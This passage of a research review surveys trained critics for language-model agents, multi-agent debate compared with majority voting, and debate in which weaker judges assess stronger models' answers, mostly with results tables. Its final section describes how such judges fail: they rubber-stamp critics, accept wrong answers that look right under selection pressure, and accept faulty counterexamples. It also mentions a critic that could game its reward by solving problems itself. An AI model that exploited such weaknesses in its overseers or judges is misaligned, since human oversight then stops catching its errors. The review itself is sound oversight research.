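Later work has trained useful critics without rewarding their verdicts. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B critic called Caddie to advise agents while they are still working. The agents answer questions from a test called MuSiQue by searching for passages and combining facts from them. In training, the agent stops at a random step and the critic writes 16 comments. The agent finishes the task once with each comment, and the critic is trained to favor the comments that led to right answers. The critic may not need a separate reward for its verdicts because it comments before there is a finished answer to damage.

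Polezhaev and colleagues trained the critic with Qwen3-4B as the actor, then paired the critic with three larger models. All four actor models could call the critic for advice up to three times per question.

| Actor | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
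| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3, a much larger model, lost eight points when it advised itself and gained 12 from the trained 4B critic. In these tests, everything an agent read and wrote had to fit within a tight limit of 8,192 tokens. In a related task, the larger actor benefited most when the critic told it to stop searching and answer, so some of Kimi's gain may come from using its limited tokens better. The gains were much smaller when agents had to search all of Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages, with Qwen3.8-27B gaining only 0.8 points.

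The study also trained the 4B actor directly, rewarding it until it stopped improving. This brought it to 49.7%, slightly above the 46.9% that the untrained actor reached with the trained critic. A new critic trained for the improved actor then raised its score to 63.6%. Anyone who can train the actor should probably do that first, but the critic still added about 14 points. The study doesn't compare the critic with a vote among several runs, although the answers are short enough to tally.

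Polezhaev and colleagues warn that their reward would fail on problems that a model can solve in one go, such as maths questions, because the critic could get the highest reward by solving the problem itself and telling the actor to copy the answer. Such a critic would have little to offer an actor stronger than itself.

### Training the actor and the critic together

Another way to use outcome rewards is to train the actor to take advice while the critic learns to give it. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, argue that a critic trained separately can write comments that are correct but ineffective, because the actor doesn't know how to use them. They set this up as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

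max over φ of U(φ, θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) is the θ that maximises L(φ, θ)

φ stands for the critic's parameters and θ for the actor's. U and L both stand for the expected reward of the revised answer. The inner problem is to find the actor that makes the best use of a given critic's comments, and the outer problem is to find the critic whose comments are best for an actor that has adapted to them. In practice, the method trains both models at once and adds a term that measures how far the current actor is from the best actor for the current critic.

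The evidence that feedback can be correct but ineffective comes mainly from an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B models on MATH-500. A judge model rated the feedback from 1 to 5 for precision, relevance and how easy it was to act on.

| Critic | Actor | Comment rating | Gain from revision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 2.1 | 9.6 points | 35.4% |
| Fixed instruction to try again | Trained | 2.1 | 7.4 points | 39.6% |
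| Trained | Untrained | 3.0 | 8.8 points | 38.0% |
| Trained | Trained, without the bilevel term | 3.6 | 9.6 points | 41.8% |
| Trained | Trained, with the bilevel term | 4.2 | 11.4 points | 46.6% |

Training only the critic raised its comments' ratings, but the untrained actor gained slightly less from them than from the untrained critic's comments. This supports the argument, though the ratings measure apparent quality, not correctness. The numbers are also noisy, because subtracting the gains from the final scores gives first-answer accuracies of 25.8% and 29.2%, even though the same untrained actor wrote the first answers in both cases.

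The bilevel term raised final accuracy by 4.8 points. By the same subtraction, about three of those points were already present in the first answers, and only 1.8 came from a larger improvement during revision.

Rewarding the 1B actor directly, with no critic, gave 36.6%, and rewarding a 3B actor gave 41.4%. The pair of 1B models therefore did better than one larger model, but the pair also makes extra calls, so a fairer comparison would be with a vote among a few answers from either actor alone. A separate critic was unnecessary, since a single 1B model trained in both roles scored 46.8%, as good as the pair. The gain came from training for both roles, which is also the main difference from the models that reviewed their own answers in 2023 without such training.

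### Critics for writing, where no answer key exists

Essays and research reports have no correct answer to check, so the reward has to come from a judge. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded a critic by how often a judge preferred the revised answer to the first one. They tested it on dialogue, summaries, question answering, maths and code, with actors of up to 70B parameters. With a LLaMA-2-7B critic trained this way, GPT-4 preferred the revisions 81.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 72.4% with an untrained LLaMA-2-70B critic and 72.6% when actors refined their own answers. A critique that reads well isn't necessarily useful, since training the 7B critic to write critiques that a judge liked gave only 72.3%.

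The reward in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* also depends on whether the critique caused the improvement. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique is valid, whether the actor followed it, whether the answer improved where the critique said it should, and whether everything stayed faithful to the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. For each first answer, the critic writes four critiques, the actor revises the answer using each one, and the critic learns from how each score compares with the average of the four.

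The researchers tested the critic on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the actor. They included the controls that Jin and colleagues lacked. The actor's first answers averaged 72.33 points.

| What the actor received before revising | Gain |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's comment on a different answer | 0.55 |
| A critique from gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 1.49 |
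| A critique from a critic rewarded only for better revisions | 2.11 |
| A critique from the critic with the full reward | 2.78 |

About a third of the full gain came from revising without a critique. Advice that would fit any answer added nothing further. The trained 8B critic's specific comments added another 1.8 points, more than three times what the 120B model's comments added over revising alone.

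The researchers also used critiques to train the actor to prefer revised answers to first ones. After this training, the actor answers without a critique. They compared three critics that started from the same 8B model but were trained by advising different actors. The Qwen3-8B actor gained 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with the critic trained for Qwen3-4B, and 2.29 with the critic trained for Llama-3.2-3B. It gained 3.08 with gpt-oss-120B, a larger model with no training as a critic, which was more than with either critic trained for another actor.

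This looks like a benefit of matching the critic to its actor, but the experiment has only one target actor, so the critic that learned from the strongest of the three actors may have become the best critic for any actor. Testing all three critics on Llama-3.2-3B would show which explanation is right, because the order should reverse if matching is responsible. Updating the critic over three rounds as the actor improved raised the total gain to 4.39 points. This is consistent with actors needing different advice as they learn, though new training material in each round could also help.

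Three students compared the results on 50 prompts without knowing which system had written which text. They preferred the actor trained with the matched critic in 35 cases and the one trained with the 120B critic in seven. The study lacks a baseline to test whether a critic is needed at all. In such a baseline, the same judge would rank several first attempts by the actor, and the actor would learn from the best and worst of them without any critiques.

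### A trained critic for Chinese grammar

The largest gain from training a critic comes from a narrow task, correcting errors in Chinese sentences. In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B critic to find three kinds of mistake in an attempted correction: missed errors, unnecessary changes, and wrong fixes to real errors. In one example, the original sentence says that the country can solve its problems "as long as" it follows a development strategy, when it should say that the strategy is necessary. The actor changed "as long as" to "need only", which has the same fault. The critic pointed out that this was still the wrong kind of condition and supplied the Chinese for "only if".

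To create the training data, a larger model compared attempted corrections with reference answers and wrote critiques. The researchers kept a critique only if a Qwen3-8B actor that followed it produced the reference sentence exactly, which left 253,223 examples. In use, the critic does not receive the reference.

The score, F0.5, combines precision P and recall R but gives more weight to precision, because an unnecessary change to a correct sentence is worse than a missed error:

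F0.5 = 1.25PR/(0.25P + R)

With an untrained Qwen3-8B as the actor and one round of revision, the results were:

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 11.5 | 19.03 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 8.4 | 15.87 |
| Trained critic, verdict only | 20.1 | 14.1 | 18.50 |
| Trained critic, full critique | 47.6 | 42.2 | 46.44 |

The untrained critic made the corrections worse. The verdict alone did not help either, so nearly all of the gain came from the explanation and the suggested wording. By supplying the missing words, the trained critic did much of the correcting itself. It had also been trained on the same collections of sentences that the test draws on, while this actor had no training on the task. The experiment does not include a score for the critic correcting sentences by itself, which would show how much the actor contributes.

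Training the actor directly worked better than training a critic for it. After fine-tuning on grammar corrections, Qwen3-8B scored 52.48 by itself, six points more than the untrained actor with the trained critic. Adding the critic to the fine-tuned actor raised the score to 54.46, almost entirely because the critic found errors that the actor had missed.

Chang and colleagues improved this further by running four separate sequences of critique and revision and keeping only the edits that appeared in at least three of them. The fine-tuned actor then reached 56.94, using about 181 tokens per sentence compared with 45 for a single answer. The untrained actor reached 53.64 with the same method, using about 446 tokens per sentence. Fine-tuning it and taking a single answer would have given nearly the same score with about a tenth of the tokens.

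More rounds of critique did little to improve the fine-tuned actor's answers, and the critic sometimes reversed its own suggestions. For a sentence about technology and national security, it repeatedly suggested replacing "a foundation for" with "a safeguard for" and then changing it back, though both were acceptable.

Sampling more answers from the untrained actor would probably not have helped, because in 16 attempts at each training sentence it produced only 1.16 different corrections on average. A vote would almost always return its first answer. Sampling can work with a better-trained actor and a way to choose between its answers. On one of the two final test sets, a rival system, EARM, scored 61.29 with a single answer, just behind the full critic system's 61.69. When EARM wrote 16 answers and picked the best with a trained scoring model, it scored 65.04.

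## Debate among equals compared with voting

Training a critic takes extra work. A simpler way to get criticism is to have several models debate a question, without training any of them as critics. A typical debate has four steps.

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the others' answers.
2. Each model reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own answer.
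3. The models repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A program counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better at arithmetic, answering factual questions and writing biographies, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). But the debate ends with a vote, and a vote among independent answers usually raises accuracy without discussion. To measure what the discussion adds, an experimenter can take a vote on the answers given before it and compare the result with the final vote.

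### Counting the answers before the debate

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting on seven tests, with five copies of the same model in each debate. Each copy read all the others' answers in a full debate, but only some of them in a sparse debate. In a centralised debate, one copy collected the answers and wrote the updated one. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests.

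| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Vote among five first answers | 76.91% | 72.42% |
| Full debate, two rounds | 73.77% | 69.29% |
| Full debate, five rounds | 70.50% | 67.61% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.30% | 69.90% |
| Sparse debate, five rounds | 71.60% | 67.52% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.51% | 60.94% |
| Centralised debate, five rounds | 66.72% | 56.70% |

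The vote beat every kind of debate, although it used only five answers, compared with 15 in a full two-round debate. Six of the nine debate averages for Qwen, including those after three rounds, were below the single-answer score, contrary to the paper's claim that debate consistently beats a single model.

With Qwen, voting scored higher overall than a full two-round debate only because of a test of plain arithmetic. The vote scored 99% on it and the debate 76%, which was worse than a single answer. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Llama's results are better evidence for voting, which beat the same kind of debate on five of the seven tests. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, a single answer scored 75.7% on school maths, a full debate 94.0% and a vote 94.3%, so voting alone could account for all of the debate's gain.

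### Why discussion may not help

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple mathematical model. Each debater has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. After reading the group's answers, the debater adds one to an answer's weight for each debater that gave it.

Suppose that a debater's weights are 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong ones, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, its own and those of four equally accurate copies. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance of a right answer is still 60%. In general, if A is the total weight before the round, N the number of answers read and p the chance of a right answer, the expected chance afterwards is

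(Ap + Np)/(A + N) = p

A particular debate may move a debater towards or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

This argument assumes that the answers a debater reads are as accurate on average as its own, so it does not cover a weak model that reads a stronger one's answers. It also assumes that the debater counts answers without weighing the reasoning behind them. Supporters of debate would dispute this second assumption, since they expect a sound argument to persuade more often than a faulty one. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual debaters stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. However, it would also stay flat if debaters did weigh the reasoning and this corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

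Even if individual accuracy stays the same, discussion can make the final vote worse. If five independent models are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they influence one another until all five agree, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, use a standard formula to describe this loss. If the errors of N noisy estimates have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging

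N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make debaters more likely to settle on right answers. When they stopped debaters from changing right answers, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%, but this rule requires knowing the right answer. When debaters kept answers that matched the majority, or sometimes adopted the majority's answer, the average reached at most 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

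### Debaters compared with models that revise alone

A model in a debate gets a second attempt as well as its peers' comments. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated these effects by running groups of ten copies of a model for three rounds under each of three conditions. In the debate condition, each copy read its nine peers' answers and shortened reasoning. In the noise condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. In the third, it revised its own answer alone. Every group ended with a vote, so the conditions differed only in what the copies read between rounds.

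The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into school maths problems, and MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 questions from GSM-Hard, and every other result comes from 100 questions. The researchers ran each question three times.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
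|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate was never the best condition. Llama's lower scores with debate could be due to chance, and the paper understates the uncertainty of its other results on 100 questions, because its error margins count three runs of one question as three separate questions. The unrelated reasoning may also have helped with maths by reminding the models of useful steps. But if peers' comments on the actual problem were valuable, they should have helped more than comments on a different one.

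The next table shows how debaters' answers changed after they read their peers, and how many tokens each method used per question.

| Test and model | Damage rate in debate | Repair rate in debate | Tokens, debate | Tokens, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9% | 18.8% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0% | 10.7% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9% | 8.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
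| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 12.9% | 18.9% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 14.8% | 17.7% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 21.4% | 15.8% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

The debates used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each copy read nine others in every round. Ministral's damage rate of 70% on GSM-Hard was probably due to the length limit rather than persuasion. The models could write only 350 tokens per turn on that test, and peers' reasoning led Ministral to write longer replies that were often cut off before the final answer. On MMLU-Hard, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, its damage rate was 14.8%.

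On MMLU-Hard, debate left the individual Qwen debaters about as accurate as before. About 60 of every 100 answers were right before the debate, so a damage rate of 12.9% lost 7.7 of them, while a repair rate of 18.9% fixed 7.6 of the 40 wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna nevertheless interpret the higher repair rate as a benefit to individual debaters and blame the vote for the poor result.

The vote does explain Qwen's result on GSM-Hard. Individual debaters finished with 56.1% accuracy, slightly above the 54.0% for copies that revised alone. Voting then added only 2.7 points for the debaters but 7.0 for the copies that revised alone, because the debaters agreed with one another much more often, which is the loss of independence that the formula describes.

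*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports a similar control with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Debate scored 56.7%, a debate with messages about other questions scored 55.0%, and a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% while using fewer tokens than either debate. The difference between debate and the vote was small enough to be due to chance. But the debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A user who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

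### Equal budgets and extra rounds

In most of these comparisons, the debate could use more computing than the vote. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models with the same number of answers for each method, comparing three copies of a model that debated for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers. On GSM8K, debate scored 91.2%, the vote 91.0% and a single answer 87.9%. On CommonsenseQA, the vote scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

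Debate among three different models did no better than voting. Across 80 such teams, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote among nine answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. Different models make different mistakes, but voting can benefit from this without any discussion.

Technical limits can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues initially found that debate trailed voting by 1.84 points in one set of comparisons, but some reasoning models had filled their context window, the maximum amount of text they could process, and returned empty answers. When the researchers reran those debates with a higher limit, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

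*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. In the debate, two copies of the model each gave an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and then a moderator decided. The last column below shows how often at least one of the three methods was right.

| Test and model | One answer | Vote among three | Debate | Any method right |
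|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

Debate was best only for Llama on MuSiQue, where it typically generated 518 tokens and voting only 26, although both had the same token limit. On GSM8K, the limit may have hurt debate, because each statement could have at most 192 tokens, while each answer in the vote could have 320. Ministral may have scored poorly with voting on GSM8K because the sampling settings were too random for arithmetic.

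The final column suggests that choosing the right method for each question could add about 14 points on MuSiQue. Some of that potential gain is due to chance, though, because three runs of a single method would also succeed on different questions.

More rounds of debate do not reliably improve accuracy. In tests by Choi and colleagues, both models were less accurate after five rounds of full debate than after two. In *Voting or Consensus*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested one to ten rounds of debate among three copies of Llama 3 8B on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, but rose sharply at the tenth. Adding debaters tended to raise accuracy slightly. Ferreira and colleagues found that accuracy in ten mixed teams rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange of answers, then stayed flat through the fifth round.

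### Debating only when it might help

If most debates are wasted, a system could hold a debate only when its first answers to a question disagree. Hu and colleagues tested this with their three-answer vote. For Llama on MuSiQue, debate changed the vote's result as follows.

| First three answers | Questions | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
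| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, the vote was right only 16% of the time, so debate had few correct answers to overturn. Using debate only on those questions gave 45.0% accuracy, 1.3 points above the best single method. The same rule gained 1.7 points for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

This rule also misses most of the useful debates. Of the 47 questions that debate corrected for Llama, 31 started with at least two matching answers, including 17 with three identical wrong ones. *SVR-MAD* (2026) skips the debate whenever all six of its models agree, which saves computation but leaves any error they all share uncorrected.

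The best evidence for debate comes from a study of two different reasoning models. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a 32B DeepSeek-R1 model on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered first and the other reviewed its answer. If they agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise, the first model could defend or change its answer, and the second could reply once more.

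In one question, talent and effort both help people get into elite institutions, and they have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The models had to determine whether talent affects effort in this group. DeepSeek answered yes, citing the strong correlation. Qwen replied that selection creates the correlation, since admitted students with less talent tend to have worked harder. In response, DeepSeek changed its answer to no, which was correct.

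Debate raised Qwen's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 87.5%. On the hardest questions, about what would have happened if something had been different, Qwen gained 8.8 points and DeepSeek 12.1. When the models disagreed at first, debate corrected far more answers than it damaged. Both final scores were higher than Qwen's score alone, so DeepSeek did not simply defer to the stronger model. This is evidence against the assumption that debaters only count answers.

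Vamosi and Forkert did not compare the debate with a vote. Two models that disagree on a yes-or-no question produce no majority, but three independent answers from Qwen would. Some of the gain may also come from giving each model another chance to work through a disputed question. DeepSeek trained its 32B model from a Qwen2.5 base, so the two models are related, and less closely related pairs might gain more.

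Another way to focus a debate is to control which answers the debaters read. Nguyen and colleagues used a filter that passes on the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority. For example, if two debaters say A and one says B, the two who said A read only the argument for B. The researchers also told the debaters the previous majority answer and how confident each peer had been. Averaged over six tests, this method beat a vote for all four small models, by 1.1 to 5.9 points. Ordinary debate beat the vote for two of the models and lost to it for the other two. The filtered debate needs extra calls for revision and filtering, so a vote given the same amount of computing would be a stricter comparison.

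A group whose members disagree may still fail to recover from a wrong first-round majority. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, debate overturned 42.9% of wrong majorities when all the debaters were copies of one model, and 63.7% in mixed teams. But *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports that all three debate methods in its test ended below 10% accuracy on economics questions that most copies of Qwen3-8B had initially answered wrong.

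Debate should have a clearer advantage when each model has different evidence, because a vote cannot combine facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on a task where five copies of Llama chose among four candidates. All five saw criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw part of the evidence for the right one. Debate chose correctly on 18.2% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used almost the same number of tokens. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and one copy that saw all the evidence scored 92.5%. All five debaters shared all their private evidence on only 6% of the questions.

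### Agreeable and contrary debaters

If debaters give in too easily, telling them to be more independent might help. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who seeks agreement even if that makes the answer less accurate. The study tried every combination of these prompts in debates between two models, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

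Pairs in which both debaters were highly agreeable usually did worst. The best pairs often combined a fairly agreeable debater with a more contrary one, and the researchers recommend this mixture. One explanation is that the contrary debater maintains an objection long enough for the other to consider it, while the agreeable one can still accept a good argument. But when Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, they did best when both were contrary.

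Personality prompts had small effects on CommonsenseQA. Two copies of Qwen scored between 81.98% and 83.87% with them and 83.62% without. Qwen paired with Llama scored between 78.95% and 82.06% with them and 81.00% without. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations of prompts, 5.9 points, came from the mixed pair on MMLU Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Yao and colleagues chose the best of 45 or 81 combinations using the same questions they used to report its score, so some of these gains would probably disappear on new questions.

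Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how often debaters echoed their peers without independent reasoning. These ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often debaters abandoned right answers. The two measures partly overlap, because a debater that switches to a peer's wrong answer also looks like it is echoing that peer.

Even the best pair of debaters on CommonsenseQA scored below the 85.5% that Qwen achieved alone. A vote between two debaters who disagree also ends in a tie. Without personality prompts, adding a third copy of Qwen raised the debate's accuracy on MMLU Pro from 66.6% to 72.1%, possibly because two debaters could then outvote the third.

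Ferreira and colleagues gave small models personas with unusual reasoning styles and found that three nearly identical personas lowered debate accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 7.3 points compared with no personas. More varied personas did less harm, and the harm tended to be smaller for stronger models.

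## A critic that argues before a weaker judge

When debaters vote on the final answer, criticism helps only if it changes their votes. In another kind of debate, which AI safety researchers have studied since 2018, a judge decides instead. The critic argues against the actor's answer, and the judge reads both sides and gives a verdict. That verdict can select the best of several answers or serve as the reward in the actor's training. The actor may never read the criticism, so the actor's failure to use good advice matters less. But the judge has to recognise good criticism, and it is usually weaker than the models it judges.

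The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. In open consultancy, the consultant model answers a question and then defends its answer. In other versions, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, even if it is wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary training with a judge's ratings, where a model succeeds by convincing the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not raise it.

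### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The same model served as actor and critic, and a weaker model from its family judged. The critic could agree or disagree with the actor's answer. None of the models had the correct solution, but the judge could see the whole problem and the actor's answer.

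The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right answers and wrong ones. If 60.8% of the answers were right, a judge that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%. The last two columns below give the share of all answers that were wrong but that the judge accepted.

| Debaters and judge | Task | F1, consultancy | F1, debate | Wrongly accepted, consultancy | Wrongly accepted, debate |
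|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 69.2 | 83.3 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76.6 | 90.6 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61.5 | 77.3 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 77.7 | 79.1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.1 | 73.9 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate helped the first three judges mainly by making them reject more wrong answers. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 61% of those after consultancy and 33% after debate. It rejected nearly the same number of correct programs in both cases.

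One of these programs had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given sum. It treated every sum from n up to a maximum as possible. Without a critic, the judge mostly repeated the examples in the problem and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which is 5 for three nodes, the judge worked through its own three-node case and rejected the program.

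Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the last two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16 to 31% with one. In the three successful pairs, the rate was between 78% and 100% in every format. These rates come from another model's ratings, which nobody checked by hand.

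In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough.

### How much the judge contributes

A judge that relies on a good critic also adopts the critic's mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers report the judges' recall on the programming problems, which is the share of answers of a given kind that a judge labels correctly. When the critic was wrong instead of right, recall fell from 87.5% to 46.6% for the larger Qwen pair, from 90.3% to 56.4% for gpt-oss, and from 77.5% to 52.2% for the smaller Qwen pair. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which probably explains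 part of the fall. But the researchers suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though the successful judges appeared to check often.

If so, the critic's own verdict should be about as accurate as the judge's. On code, the larger Qwen critic judged 89.4% of the answers correctly, and its judge got 87.9% right after a full debate. On the puzzles, the Gemini judge beat its critic by only about one puzzle, and the Claude judge by about three. A weaker judge is mainly useful because people may trust it more than the critic, but these critics had no incentive to mislead. One commenter objected that the system was therefore closer to an assisted grader than to an adversarial debate.

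The gain also depended on how good the judge was without help. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the 35B judge a simpler prompt cut the gain to 7.3 points, because the original prompt had made that judge too likely to reject right answers in consultancy. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which was within the noise.

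Rebuttals added no measurable benefit when the judge gave a single verdict. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first comment agreed 94 to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate.

On mathematics problems, which the researchers added later, debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. For gpt-oss, however, the judge scored 74.6 after debate, 68.2 after consultancy and 75.0 when it saw only the answer. Debate avoided the harm done by one-sided argument, but it was no better than no argument. Comparing debate only with consultancy can therefore make a critic look more useful than it is.

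### Choosing among answers

More accurate verdicts are useful only if they lead to better answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 with best-of-n selection, in which the actor writes n answers and the judge picks the final one. This can substitute for training and takes less compute, because both methods favour whatever the judge rewards.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode turned off. For each question, it wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict, and its probability of saying "yes" was the answer's score. If N answers are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-n selects the one with rank k is

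(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below k. With 50 answers, the answer the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers applied the same method in reverse to the critic, favouring critiques that lowered the judge's score.

The 28 test questions covered programming, puzzles and formal proofs, and Sonnet usually got them wrong. Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming questions raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy, because the judge favoured wrong answers that looked right. On the puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving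 the actor as many thinking tokens as the debate used produced less accurate answers than the debate on programming and puzzles, but more accurate ones on proofs. GPT-5.4-mini and other debaters and judges gave broadly similar results.

Selecting the critic's most damaging comments in addition to the actor's best answers made no clear difference. This is only weak evidence of no effect, because the test had few questions and the estimates became noisier as selection increased. The version without critic selection also averaged the judge's score over many critiques. A follow-up comment on the study reports that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had little effect in most settings. Several ordinary critiques may therefore be more useful than the single harshest one.

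An example from the study shows that a critique can lower an answer's score even when its reasoning is wrong. The problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. The actor had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) from a single example. The critique tested two arms of length one, for which the formula gives 6, and stated that the right answer was 4. The judge's score fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more on average. The judge was right to reject the formula, but it did so by accepting faulty arithmetic.

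### Training against a judge

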